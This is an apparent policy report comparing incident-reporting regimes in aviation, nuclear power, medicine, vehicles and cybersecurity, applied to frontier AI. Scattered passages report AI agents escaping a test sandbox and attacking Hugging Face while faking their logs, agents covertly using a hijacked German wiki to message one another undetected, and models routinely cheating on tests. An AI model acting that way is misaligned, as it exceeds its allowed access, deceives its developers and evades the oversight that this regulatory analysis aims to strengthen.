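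Another difficulty is that one of the models was unreleased. Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and he reads the duty as applying only to models already on it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues instead that the Act may cover models a company never releases. As MLex (2026) explains, the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how that applies to a test that was supposed to stay in a sandbox but did not.

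Küsters's reading is more convincing for the agents' time inside the sandbox than for their time on Hugging Face's servers, because an attack on a real company is hardly research, whatever the developer intended. His argument about the market is also weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling it. It is still a serious argument for the other model, which OpenAI has described as mainly responsible, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

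Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. For example, an incident would not be reportable if a developer that had not signed the code of practice were testing a model it had never sold, and the model escaped and sent messages through somebody else's website without damaging anything. No listed harm would have occurred, the code would not apply, and the developer could claim the research exemption.

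OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, so that incident was reported whichever reading of the Act is correct. Another company might read the Act more narrowly and not report a similar breach.

### Where to set the threshold

Arnold and Llerena argue for a lower threshold mainly because current laws make reporting depend on facts that come out in an investigation, which usually starts with a report. To decide whether the deception category applied, someone would need to know whether the agents had hidden what they were doing, whether their instructions had pushed them towards it, and how hard the sandbox was to escape. The Hugging Face breach supports their argument. The faked logs became public about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and only because OpenAI had chosen to let investigators in.

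Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of whatever is most likely to change how governments and the public understand risk. That would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and cyberattacks, and failures of safety or security measures. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even if no one was hurt. Regulators could adjust the list, since an event that is surprising today may be routine and well understood in two years. They also want state agencies to pass reports on to officials who can act on them, because a report that stays with an agency with little authority takes as much work to write and does little good.

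GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, likewise recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Including internal use makes sense because a developer's most capable models are usually not yet released, and it may run them with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in this test. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

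The EU has reached a partial compromise on near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that near misses appear three times in the code of practice but nowhere in the AI Act. Developers that have signed the code must use information about near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. Near misses can also be grounds for updating the report a developer keeps on each model. Developers do not have to report each near miss as a serious incident. This is much less burdensome than compulsory reporting, but it relies on companies to notice their own near misses and judge them honestly.

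A company cannot learn from a near miss it has not noticed, whatever the code requires. This happened with the German wiki in the title of TNW's article. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over the dormant wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. Outside researchers found the posts, which OpenAI's own monitoring had missed.

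OpenAI reported the wiki case to the Commission, although Hennis doubts that the Act required it to. He thinks the code makes doubtful cases easier to report because it states that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which may partly explain OpenAI's decision. But newspapers had already covered the case by the time the Commission confirmed the report, so it is poor evidence that companies will volunteer near misses nobody else knows about.

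The most practical objection to a lower threshold is overload. Arnold and Llerena themselves mention an earlier METR study in which models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt were reportable, a developer running thousands of tests could send an agency more reports than it could handle. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same difficulty inside companies, where staff already have to check large numbers of automatic alerts. However, very few companies train frontier models, so an agency would deal with far fewer organisations than a hospital regulator does.

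Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the volume and cost of reporting. Companies could report most events at regular intervals, combined and without identifying details, and send urgent reports only for the most severe. If writing a full report would interfere with containing an incident, a simple notice would be enough until the incident was over. They also warn against tying the reporting duty to a company's own risk assessments unless the law sets minimum standards for them, because the company could otherwise avoid reporting by doing less assessment.

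Individual reports need not take much work. California's form has only four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Deciding whether an event qualifies is harder, and a lower threshold does not automatically make that easier. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have needed legal advice on "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased". Under Arnold and Llerena's proposal, it would need advice on "unexpected", which depends on who expected what. If companies find the EU's "serious harm" too vague, they will like "unexpected" even less, particularly where they face a fine for getting it wrong. Letting regulators refine the categories would help eventually, but the first few companies to report would still have to guess which events qualify.

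A threshold based on observable facts, like the one in data protection law, would be easier to apply. As HSF Kramer explains, the European and British definitions of a personal data breach cover accidental as well as unlawful access, and it makes no difference whether the intruder was a person or a machine. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require a report whenever an agent gets into an outside system that nobody authorised it to use. OpenAI could have applied that test to the Hugging Face breach as soon as it knew that the agents were its own, without first deciding whether they had deceived anyone. The rule would not cover stolen weights or a model that deceives its developer without leaving the sandbox, so those would need separate categories.

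## Confidential reporting in aviation and nuclear power

In aviation and nuclear power, operators must report a fixed list of serious events to the government, and separate channels collect smaller problems that the industry can learn from. Each industry built these channels after an accident of a kind that another operator had earlier narrowly avoided.

### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and just missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002, explains that the United pilots reported the incident to their company's new internal reporting programme, which warned all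 of United's pilots, but United had no way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. It promised not to discipline most people who reported, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aeronautical research and cannot punish pilots, to take over. Reynard, who directed the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), describes NASA's role as that of an "honest broker" in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The ASRS opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA still funds it.

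### How ASRS handles a report

In one report in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), a private pilot describes straying half a mile into the controlled airspace around Monterey, California, for about a minute. The pilot had called the controllers at least four times without an answer. Radar could have recorded the incursion, but the explanation had to come from the pilot, who blamed their own loss of awareness and choice of route, as well as poor radio reception south of Carmel that they had noticed for years.

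An aviation safety report to NASA has two parts, an account of the event and an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the account describes a crime or an accident. Confidentiality does not cover those cases, so NASA sends the report, with the name still attached, to the FAA and either the Department of Justice or the accident investigators.

An analyst reads the other reports. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, and NASA does not let them also work for the FAA or an airline. While the strip is attached, the analyst can phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. The analyst deletes the names of people and companies and the aircraft's number, then records what went wrong and what prevented an accident. NASA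 publishes a selection of these reports in an online database.

The nurse in the hospital example had to choose between anonymity and follow-up questions. ASRS allows both by keeping reports confidential while the analyst needs to ask questions and making them anonymous afterwards. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody had breached that confidentiality under NASA's management.

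If a report suggests an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever could fix it, such as the FAA or an airport. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, ASRS received 1,464 reports and sent 130 alert bulletins in its first quarter, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of the bulletins. NASA cannot order anyone to act, and it does not check whether reports are true. Reynard explains that the system's mandate forbids analysts to contact other people to confirm or refute a report, so an alert is a request to look into an unconfirmed hazard.

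ASRS received 11,992 reports in June 2026, 48% of them from airline pilots, and issued 35 alerts. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts since 1976. Most reports no longer come directly from the person involved. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA expected up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, 85% of them forwarded by airlines from their own reporting systems. The processing contract costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

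### What the reporter gets in return

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection, and the difference matters for the safe harbours now proposed for AI. "Use immunity" means the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. The FAA put this into a regulation in 1979. "Transactional immunity" means the FAA waives the penalty even if it learns of the violation another way, such as from radar.

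The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The person must also use the date-stamped strip to prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. If the FAA had opened a case over the Monterey incursion, the pilot could have produced the strip without NASA revealing anything. The FAA could still have recorded a violation, but it would not have imposed a fine or suspended the pilot's licence.

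The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979 after a controversy over whether it was needed. Reynard believes keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He considers use immunity essential but thinks a system could conceivably succeed without the waiver. ASRS has always had both, so its record cannot show how much each contributes.

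### Compulsory notification and independent investigation

ASRS does not cover accidents because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) handles them. US aircraft operators must immediately notify the NTSB of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. They must also file a written report on an accident within ten days.

The NTSB investigates but does not regulate. Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. American law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers can take part in investigations, and Wei and Heim note that access to information about the accident gives them a reason to do so.

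Investigators who do not assign legal blame can still say plainly who failed. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its list of causes with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to review it regularly. The board made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Investigators within the FAA would have found it harder to criticize the agency this way. The FAA has to respond to the recommendations, but the board cannot make it adopt them.

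The collision also shows that reports achieve little if nobody acts on them. The NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that, according to the FAA's own data, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of aeroplanes 4,067 times between January 2018 and February 2025, and within 500 feet 348 times. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* describes an earlier near miss, in which an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter. A working group set up afterwards recommended moving or removing the route, but the FAA did neither.

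Part of the trouble was that close calls had become routine. A manager at the control tower testified that controllers would "just make it work". People report what seems unusual to them, so a danger they meet every day can go unreported. The NTSB now wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them, which would not depend on whether anyone found an encounter unusual. Similarly, if a developer's models routinely cheat on tests, its staff could stop reporting it.

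### Tiered reports in nuclear power

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, also followed a similar incident elsewhere. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there misjudged the situation in a similar way, but the reactor was at low power and they caught the problem in time. Nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

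American nuclear plants report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the scheme the NRC adopted in 2000, the reporting deadline depends on the kind of event.

| Deadline | Examples of what a plant must report |
|---|---|
| One hour, by telephone | The plant declares an emergency, or departs from its licence conditions to protect the public |
| Four hours, by telephone | The protection system shuts down a running reactor, or the plant begins a shutdown that its operating limits require |
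| Eight hours, by telephone | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded, or a condition could have prevented a safety system from doing its job |
| 60 days, in writing | A full report on many of the same events, with causes, safety consequences, corrective action, earlier similar events at the plant, and the make and model of any failed part |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to report some hazards and near misses, because its rules cover conditions that "could have prevented" a safety system from doing its job. A plant that finds both of its backup pumps broken during a routine test must call the NRC, even if nobody needed the pumps that day. California's law on frontier models in most cases requires a report only after someone has been killed or injured.

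A plant can also withdraw a notification if it later finds that the event was not reportable. It can therefore call before it has determined whether the law requires a report, which would have been useful in the Hugging Face case.

This works because a reactor's licence sets out its operating limits, and engineers agree on which systems keep it safe. AI developers have no equivalent list of limits and safety systems, but after the events of 2026, the sandbox that confines an agent during a test and the monitoring meant to detect its escape seem fairly obvious entries. A rule could require developers to report when either one fails, even if nobody is hurt.

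### The industry's own exchange

The companies that run American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO analyses events from all the plants and sends the lessons to every member. It also inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other plants, who know the work and can recognise a neglected control room.

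INPO keeps its ratings of plants confidential, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A poorly run plant therefore faces embarrassment and higher costs without any public penalty. However, outsiders cannot judge whether INPO's inspections are strict enough. This is easier to accept because the NRC also inspects the plants and can shut them down.

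Similar exchanges exist between countries. Plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, to share events and review one another's plants. Governments exchange reports through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which, as Wei and Heim note, has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Because countries choose which events to submit, these systems are more useful for sharing lessons than for counting failures.

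### Evidence that reporting works

NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several changes in aviation, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. Nobody has shown how many accidents such changes prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and air traffic control may explain some of the gain. The evidence that ASRS finds hazards is much stronger than the evidence on how many lives it has saved.

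Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. These figures support collecting reports from several groups, but bird strikes are unusually easy to report. They often leave a dent or a carcass, and nobody blames the pilot. The share reported is probably much lower for mistakes that only the pilot noticed.

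Voluntary reports cannot yield a failure rate without an estimate of the share of events that people report. The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by that share, and usually both are unknown. For example, ACSF, an American charity for charter and business aviation, runs a voluntary programme whose monthly reports fell 30%, from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June (*ASAP Mid Year Safety Review*, 2025). Events might have become 30% rarer, or their number might have stayed the same while the share that people reported fell, for example from 50% to 35%. ACSF listed better safety, the end of winter weather and lower participation as possible explanations, but the count alone cannot show how much each contributed.

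Voluntary reports are also a skewed sample. Airline pilots filed 5,792 ASRS reports in June 2026 and mechanics filed 289, but this does not mean that pilots make twenty times as many mistakes. Pilots who fear a penalty have an extra reason to file, because a report can earn them the waiver. NASA's paper warns that people sometimes mistake the reports for a representative sample. A count of reports about AI models would be skewed in the same way, so the most widely used model, or the one with the easiest reporting form, could look the most dangerous.

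Copying the design of ASRS does not guarantee success. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system for trains, which NASA also runs and which also offers confidentiality and protection from penalties. NASA expected about 4,000 rail reports a year, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and that some of those later left because they thought the system ineffective. The protections were not enough without the companies' support.

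### What AI has in common with these industries

AI is most like aviation and nuclear power in that many operators use the same equipment. Thousands of organisations can run the same model, so a report from one hospital could protect all the others, as a report about the Dulles approach could have protected Flight 514. But developers change their models often, and deployers add their own instructions and data. A chatbot's fault might have disappeared or moved elsewhere by the time anyone read the report, whereas the hazard near Dulles remained six weeks later, so AI reports would need to identify the exact model version and set-up.

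The small number of frontier developers would make a body like INPO practical, but it would also make ASRS's practice of removing names nearly useless for company reports. A pilot who reports to ASRS is one of many thousands, but readers would still recognize OpenAI in an unnamed account of an unreleased model breaking into Hugging Face. Removing names would protect employees of deployers, such as nurses, much better.

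Developers may also be less willing to cooperate than the nuclear companies were. After Three Mile Island, an accident at any plant threatened public support for every plant. If a rival's system failed, an AI developer might instead hope to win its customers. Wei and Heim point out that developers have been reluctant to share technical details that others might need in order to learn from a failure. They also worry that copying the FAA's close relationship with airlines could leave an AI regulator serving the industry.

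The FAA's waiver is valuable because pilots have licences they could lose. AI engineers usually have no such licence and are more likely to fear being fired or sued, which a regulator's waiver would not prevent. Some of the FAA's other reporting programmes depend on labour unions as partners, and Wei and Heim note that AI companies have almost no unions. Pilots are also trained to recognise when a flight is going wrong, whereas most chatbot users are not trained to recognise a wrong answer and often ask because they don't know the right one.

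ASRS gets much of its value from asking the people involved why they acted as they did. In a break-out, the main participant is an AI agent, whose account may be unreliable. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, faked parts of their logs. However, a developer can rerun the same model hundreds of times under similar conditions, while a crash investigator cannot rerun a pilot's decisions.

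A plane crash is hard to hide, so an airline has little to gain by not reporting one. AI incidents can go unnoticed even by the company responsible, as the German wiki case did, so a legal duty to report needs a duty to monitor alongside it.

AI also has no established counterpart to the NTSB. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI allowed it to, whereas the NTSB does not need an airline's permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could handle many of the problems that AI incident reports uncover. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of morphine, because health regulators already investigate medication errors, but less so for an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company, because no existing regulator has much experience investigating why a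 model did that.

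## Compulsory reporting in medicine, road vehicles and cybersecurity

Pilots can trust NASA with reports of their mistakes because it cannot punish them, whereas companies that make medicines or cars must report to the agencies that regulate them. A legal duty brings in reports that companies might not file voluntarily, but the law must then specify when the reporting period starts, which of several companies must report, and how sure a company must be of the cause.

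### Medicines and medical devices

In medicine, an adverse event is a harm that follows the use of a drug or device, whether or not the product caused it. American manufacturers must by law report certain adverse events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. Wei and Heim describe MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme, as one main system with different forms for different groups.

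A single report rarely proves anything. A patient whose liver fails after taking a new painkiller may also drink heavily or take three other drugs. But a regulator can compare reports to find a signal, a pattern that justifies a closer look. Suppose 20 of its 400 reports about the painkiller (5%) mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other painkillers. The drug might be harming livers, or a newspaper story might have prompted patients with liver failure to report it. Researchers can find out by comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not.

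The same method could have helped with the hospital chatbot. If 5% of the reports about it had concerned children's doses, compared with 1% for similar products, the firm would have had reason to check how the chatbot handled a patient's age, even though no report mentioned the faulty search.

Spotting problems depends on hearing from enough people. Wei and Heim cite an emergency department study in which reports from healthcare staff most often identified new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also helped identify them. Pesticide reports come from an even wider group, including farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, because pesticides can harm people far from the field.

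General-purpose AI spreads its harms in a similar way, and the people involved know different things. A patient can describe what a chatbot told them but probably can't name the model version. The developer knows the version but not what the patient did next. Separate forms that feed a common database make more sense than a single form, because a long form would put off patients and a short one would get too little information from developers. The forms would need some shared fields, such as product and date, to make it possible to match the two accounts.

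### Crashes involving automated driving

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order went to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relied on the agency's existing legal power to demand reports.

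The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control speed together but requires the driver to pay attention throughout. Manufacturers already sent the agency quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries, but those reports did not identify which vehicles had either technology. Other reporting systems may have the same gap for AI, since a hospital's report of a medication error need not record that a chatbot suggested the dose.

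The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time during the 30 seconds before impact. A crash therefore counts even if the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

| System | Crashes that a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five calendar days after the company receives notice |
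| Automated driving only | A vehicle needed towing | Five calendar days after notice |
| Automated driving only | Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | The 15th of the following month |

A company can apply these tests, such as whether a vehicle was towed, without deciding whether the software was at fault. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it has not verified the facts. Under Singapore's data protection law, by contrast, the deadline starts only after an assessment that can take a month.

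The order also covers prototypes on public roads, which avoids the dispute that the EU AI Act has caused over unreleased models. A rule that made break-outs reportable would also avoid this dispute, because it would apply whether or not the model was on sale.

Near misses are the main omission. If a self-driving car swerves and narrowly misses a cyclist, nobody has to report it, although the agency can consider such events when deciding whether to investigate.

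Agency staff screen the reports, choose crashes to investigate and look for patterns that suggest a defect. If they find a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes most of each report, reasoning that police records and crash databases already make this kind of information public. Companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outside researchers would probably miss the written account most, because it explains what happened.

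### Three rounds of amendments

The first amendment to NHTSA's Standing General Order, in August 2021, changed little of substance. Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* that the second, which took effect in May 2023, introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes. Until the third amendment took effect in June 2025, companies still had only one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user.

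NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why the agency dropped the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, but the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Several companies and other commenters had argued that a one-day report was more likely to contain mistakes. The agency concluded that a five-day deadline would preserve the reports' value for investigations.

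The third amendment also ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report and removed some questions from the form. The agency could make these cuts because it had years of reports and knew which ones had helped. This is a good argument for starting with a provisional threshold, as Singapore could have done for "severe" AI incidents. Bommasani and colleagues similarly advise policymakers to plan to update thresholds and, if necessary, replace the measures behind them.

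### Why crash counts mislead without miles driven

NHTSA expects about 5,425 initial reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 driver assistance. The first figure includes 2,615 minor crashes of a kind that makers of driver assistance don't have to report. Even without those, the totals are a poor measure of which system is safer, because they depend on how far people drive with each.

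As with pilots' voluntary reports, the count also depends on the share of events that people report:

reports = miles driven × crashes per mile × share of crashes reported

Suppose company A reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles driven with the system on, and company B reports ten over one million miles. A has ten times as many reports but looks five times safer, because it has two reports per million miles and B has ten.

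That conclusion assumes both companies hear about the same share of their crashes, which is unlikely. An operator that monitors its own fleet closely will learn of nearly every crash, while a maker of privately owned cars may depend on customers or the news. If B reports every crash and A hears of only one in ten, A's cars have had 1,000 crashes, or 20 per million miles, which is twice B's rate. A fair comparison would also account for the type of driving, since a mile of empty motorway is easier than a mile of city streets.

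The order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to get the mileage elsewhere. NHTSA says that each company's share of the reports will probably vary with how much people use its systems. After June 2025, companies no longer had to report some minor crashes or duplicate each other's reports, so a fall in total reports would not by itself mean that the roads were safer.

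The agency can do much of its work without a crash rate, because a single crash can expose a defect. It needs a rate to compare companies or to judge whether a system is improving, and the same is true of AI. If 700 agents join an attack, the rate is 70% in a test of 1,000 agents but 0.7% in a test of 100,000. Developers could report how many tasks their agents ran with access to outside systems, or how many medical questions their chatbots answered. They have this information, although they may regard it as a trade secret.

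Measuring the share of incidents that people report is harder because it requires an independent count of incidents. A chatbot's developer could get one by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations. If they found 50 dangerous answers and users had reported two of them, the reporting share would be 4%.

### Early warnings and full reports under NIS2

The European Union's NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity rules for organisations that it classes as essential or important, including many cloud companies, data centres and search engines. They must report significant incidents to a national authority or to a computer security incident response team, a group of specialists who help organisations deal with attacks. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. Unlike California's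 definition for frontier models, this one covers serious potential harm in general.

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the organisation becomes aware of the incident | Whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and whether the incident could affect other countries |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | Updates, a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces of the attack |
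| Final report | One month after the notification | A detailed description, the likely cause, the measures taken and any effects in other countries |

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report then and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. The authority can also ask for updates in between.

The early warning is separate because the two main uses of a report require different timing. A quick warning can stop an attack from spreading and lets the victim ask for help. Learning from the attack requires knowing its cause, which may take weeks to establish. If the whole report were due within 24 hours, companies would have to guess at the cause, but a deadline of a month would be too late to warn the next victim. The directive limits the early warning to what the authority needs to know, partly so that the people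 containing the attack don't have to stop to write a report.

The authority must also reply without undue delay, if possible within 24 hours of the early warning, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on limiting the damage. This duty makes the short deadline easier to justify than the one-day deadline for American crash reports, which often led to no action for days. Another reason for the short deadline is that an intruder may still be moving through the network when the organisation reports the incident, whereas a crash is already over.

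An AI incident can seem to be over when it is still going on. The wrong morphine dose looks like a crash, finished once the nurse has caught it, but the faulty search is still giving wrong answers in the other hospitals. A short warning within a day would be worthwhile if the recipient could get the firm to switch off dosing answers for children. If the recipient would only file the warning, the hospital might as well take a week and send a more complete report.

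Staged reporting would have suited the Hugging Face breach, because the company detected the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. It could have sent an early warning and added details later. The question about malicious acts would have been awkward, since the attack turned out to be an accident. A form for AI incidents should allow "unknown" as an answer.

NIS2 does not create a public list of individual incidents. After consulting the affected organisation, authorities may inform the public or require the organisation to do so, for instance when public awareness would help contain an attack. Each country also sends anonymised summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, every three months. This is more secretive than the American crash database, but details of an unrepaired weakness could help attackers, a risk that crash reports rarely carry. For AI, a regulator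 could reasonably publish a chatbot's medical errors quickly but withhold details of how a system escaped its sandbox until other developers had checked their own.

### The unfinished American rule

In March 2022 the United States adopted the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It will require organisations in critical sectors to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a qualifying cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. This duty had still not taken effect by November 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA, while other organisations could choose to.

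Congress left the details to CISA and gave it 18 months after publishing a proposed rule to issue the final one, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline. A lapse in government funding in spring 2026 then delayed meetings with industry, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending when Mascellino wrote.

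Many companies want the rule to cover fewer organisations, require less work and fit better with other reporting duties. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (October 2026) notes that the draft final rule is not public, so it is unclear how far CISA has changed the proposal in response.

The vehicle safety agency moved much faster, and its first order applied to crashes that companies learned of ten or more days after receiving it. The comparison is a little unfair because the agency already had the legal power and had to deal with only about a hundred named companies, while CIRCIA will cover large parts of the economy. But frontier AI is closer to the vehicle case because it has few developers, and they are easy to name. An AI law that leaves its reporting threshold to later rules should at least include an interim one, or companies may go years without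 having to report anything.

### Staff to read the reports

NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates. It estimates that initial screening will take staff about 15 minutes for three-quarters of them and two hours on average for the rest. That comes to roughly 6,582 hours a year, the work of three or four full-time employees, at a cost of about $708,000, not including investigations.

Each AI report would probably take longer to screen than a crash report, which has standard fields and lets an analyst see at once whether an air bag went off. A developer's account of a break-out might require someone to read thousands of lines of agent logs, some of them faked. But a regulator of frontier models would receive far fewer than 9,574 reports under any threshold lawmakers have adopted so far. A few specialists might be enough to read them, if the agency could hire people whom the developers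 also want.

CISA's experience suggests that agencies cannot assume they will have enough staff. According to Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, the agency was still trying to fill hundreds of vacancies in September 2026 while finishing the CIRCIA rule. Better forms can help a little. CISA's voluntary form, introduced in November 2026, uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' behaviour, which should make it easier to recognise when several reports describe the same campaign.

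### The cost of duplicate duties

Under the early versions of the crash order, a car's manufacturer, the developer of its software and its operator could all have to report the same crash. NHTSA found that the extra reports added little and sometimes confused staff, who could not immediately tell that they already knew about the crash. Now one report is enough, unless another company has materially different information. Each company must either report or make sure that another has done so, which prevents them all from assuming that somebody else did.

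This would be a good rule for AI, but the exception would apply more often. In the morphine case, the hospital knows what happened to the child, the chatbot firm has the record of the update, and the developer may be the only one that knows whether other customers had the same problem. Their reports would overlap less than two accounts of the same collision, so a shared case number would be more useful than a ban on duplicates.

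One company may have to report the same event to several agencies. If an AI agent broke into a European cloud company and copied its customers' records, the company might have to notify one authority under NIS2 and another under data protection law, while the agent's developer might have to notify the AI Office. NIS2 states that overlapping duties create extra work and uncertainty, and it encourages countries to set up a single entry point for reports.

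In October 2026, EU member governments backed one entry point for incident reports in each country instead of a proposed single one for the whole EU, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The plan was not settled, because they had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament. In the United States, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

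A shared entry point would save companies from entering the same facts several times, but they would still have to decide whether an event is "significant" under one law and "serious" under another. A shared early warning could postpone that legal work. The company would send the basic facts once, and every relevant authority would see them. After its engineers had contained the incident, its lawyers could decide which full reports it had to file.

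## Reporting to European authorities

The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents under two articles. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers of these systems report to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks products already on sale. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mostly means models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers report to the AI Office in Brussels.

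One fault can trigger both duties. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, and the tool rejects nearly every applicant with a foreign-sounding name. As the tool's developer, the firm would report under Article 73. If the bias came from the model, the model's developer might also have to report under Article 55. Article 73's precise deadlines apply to almost nothing yet, and Article 55, which is already in effect, sets no deadline in days.

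### High-risk systems

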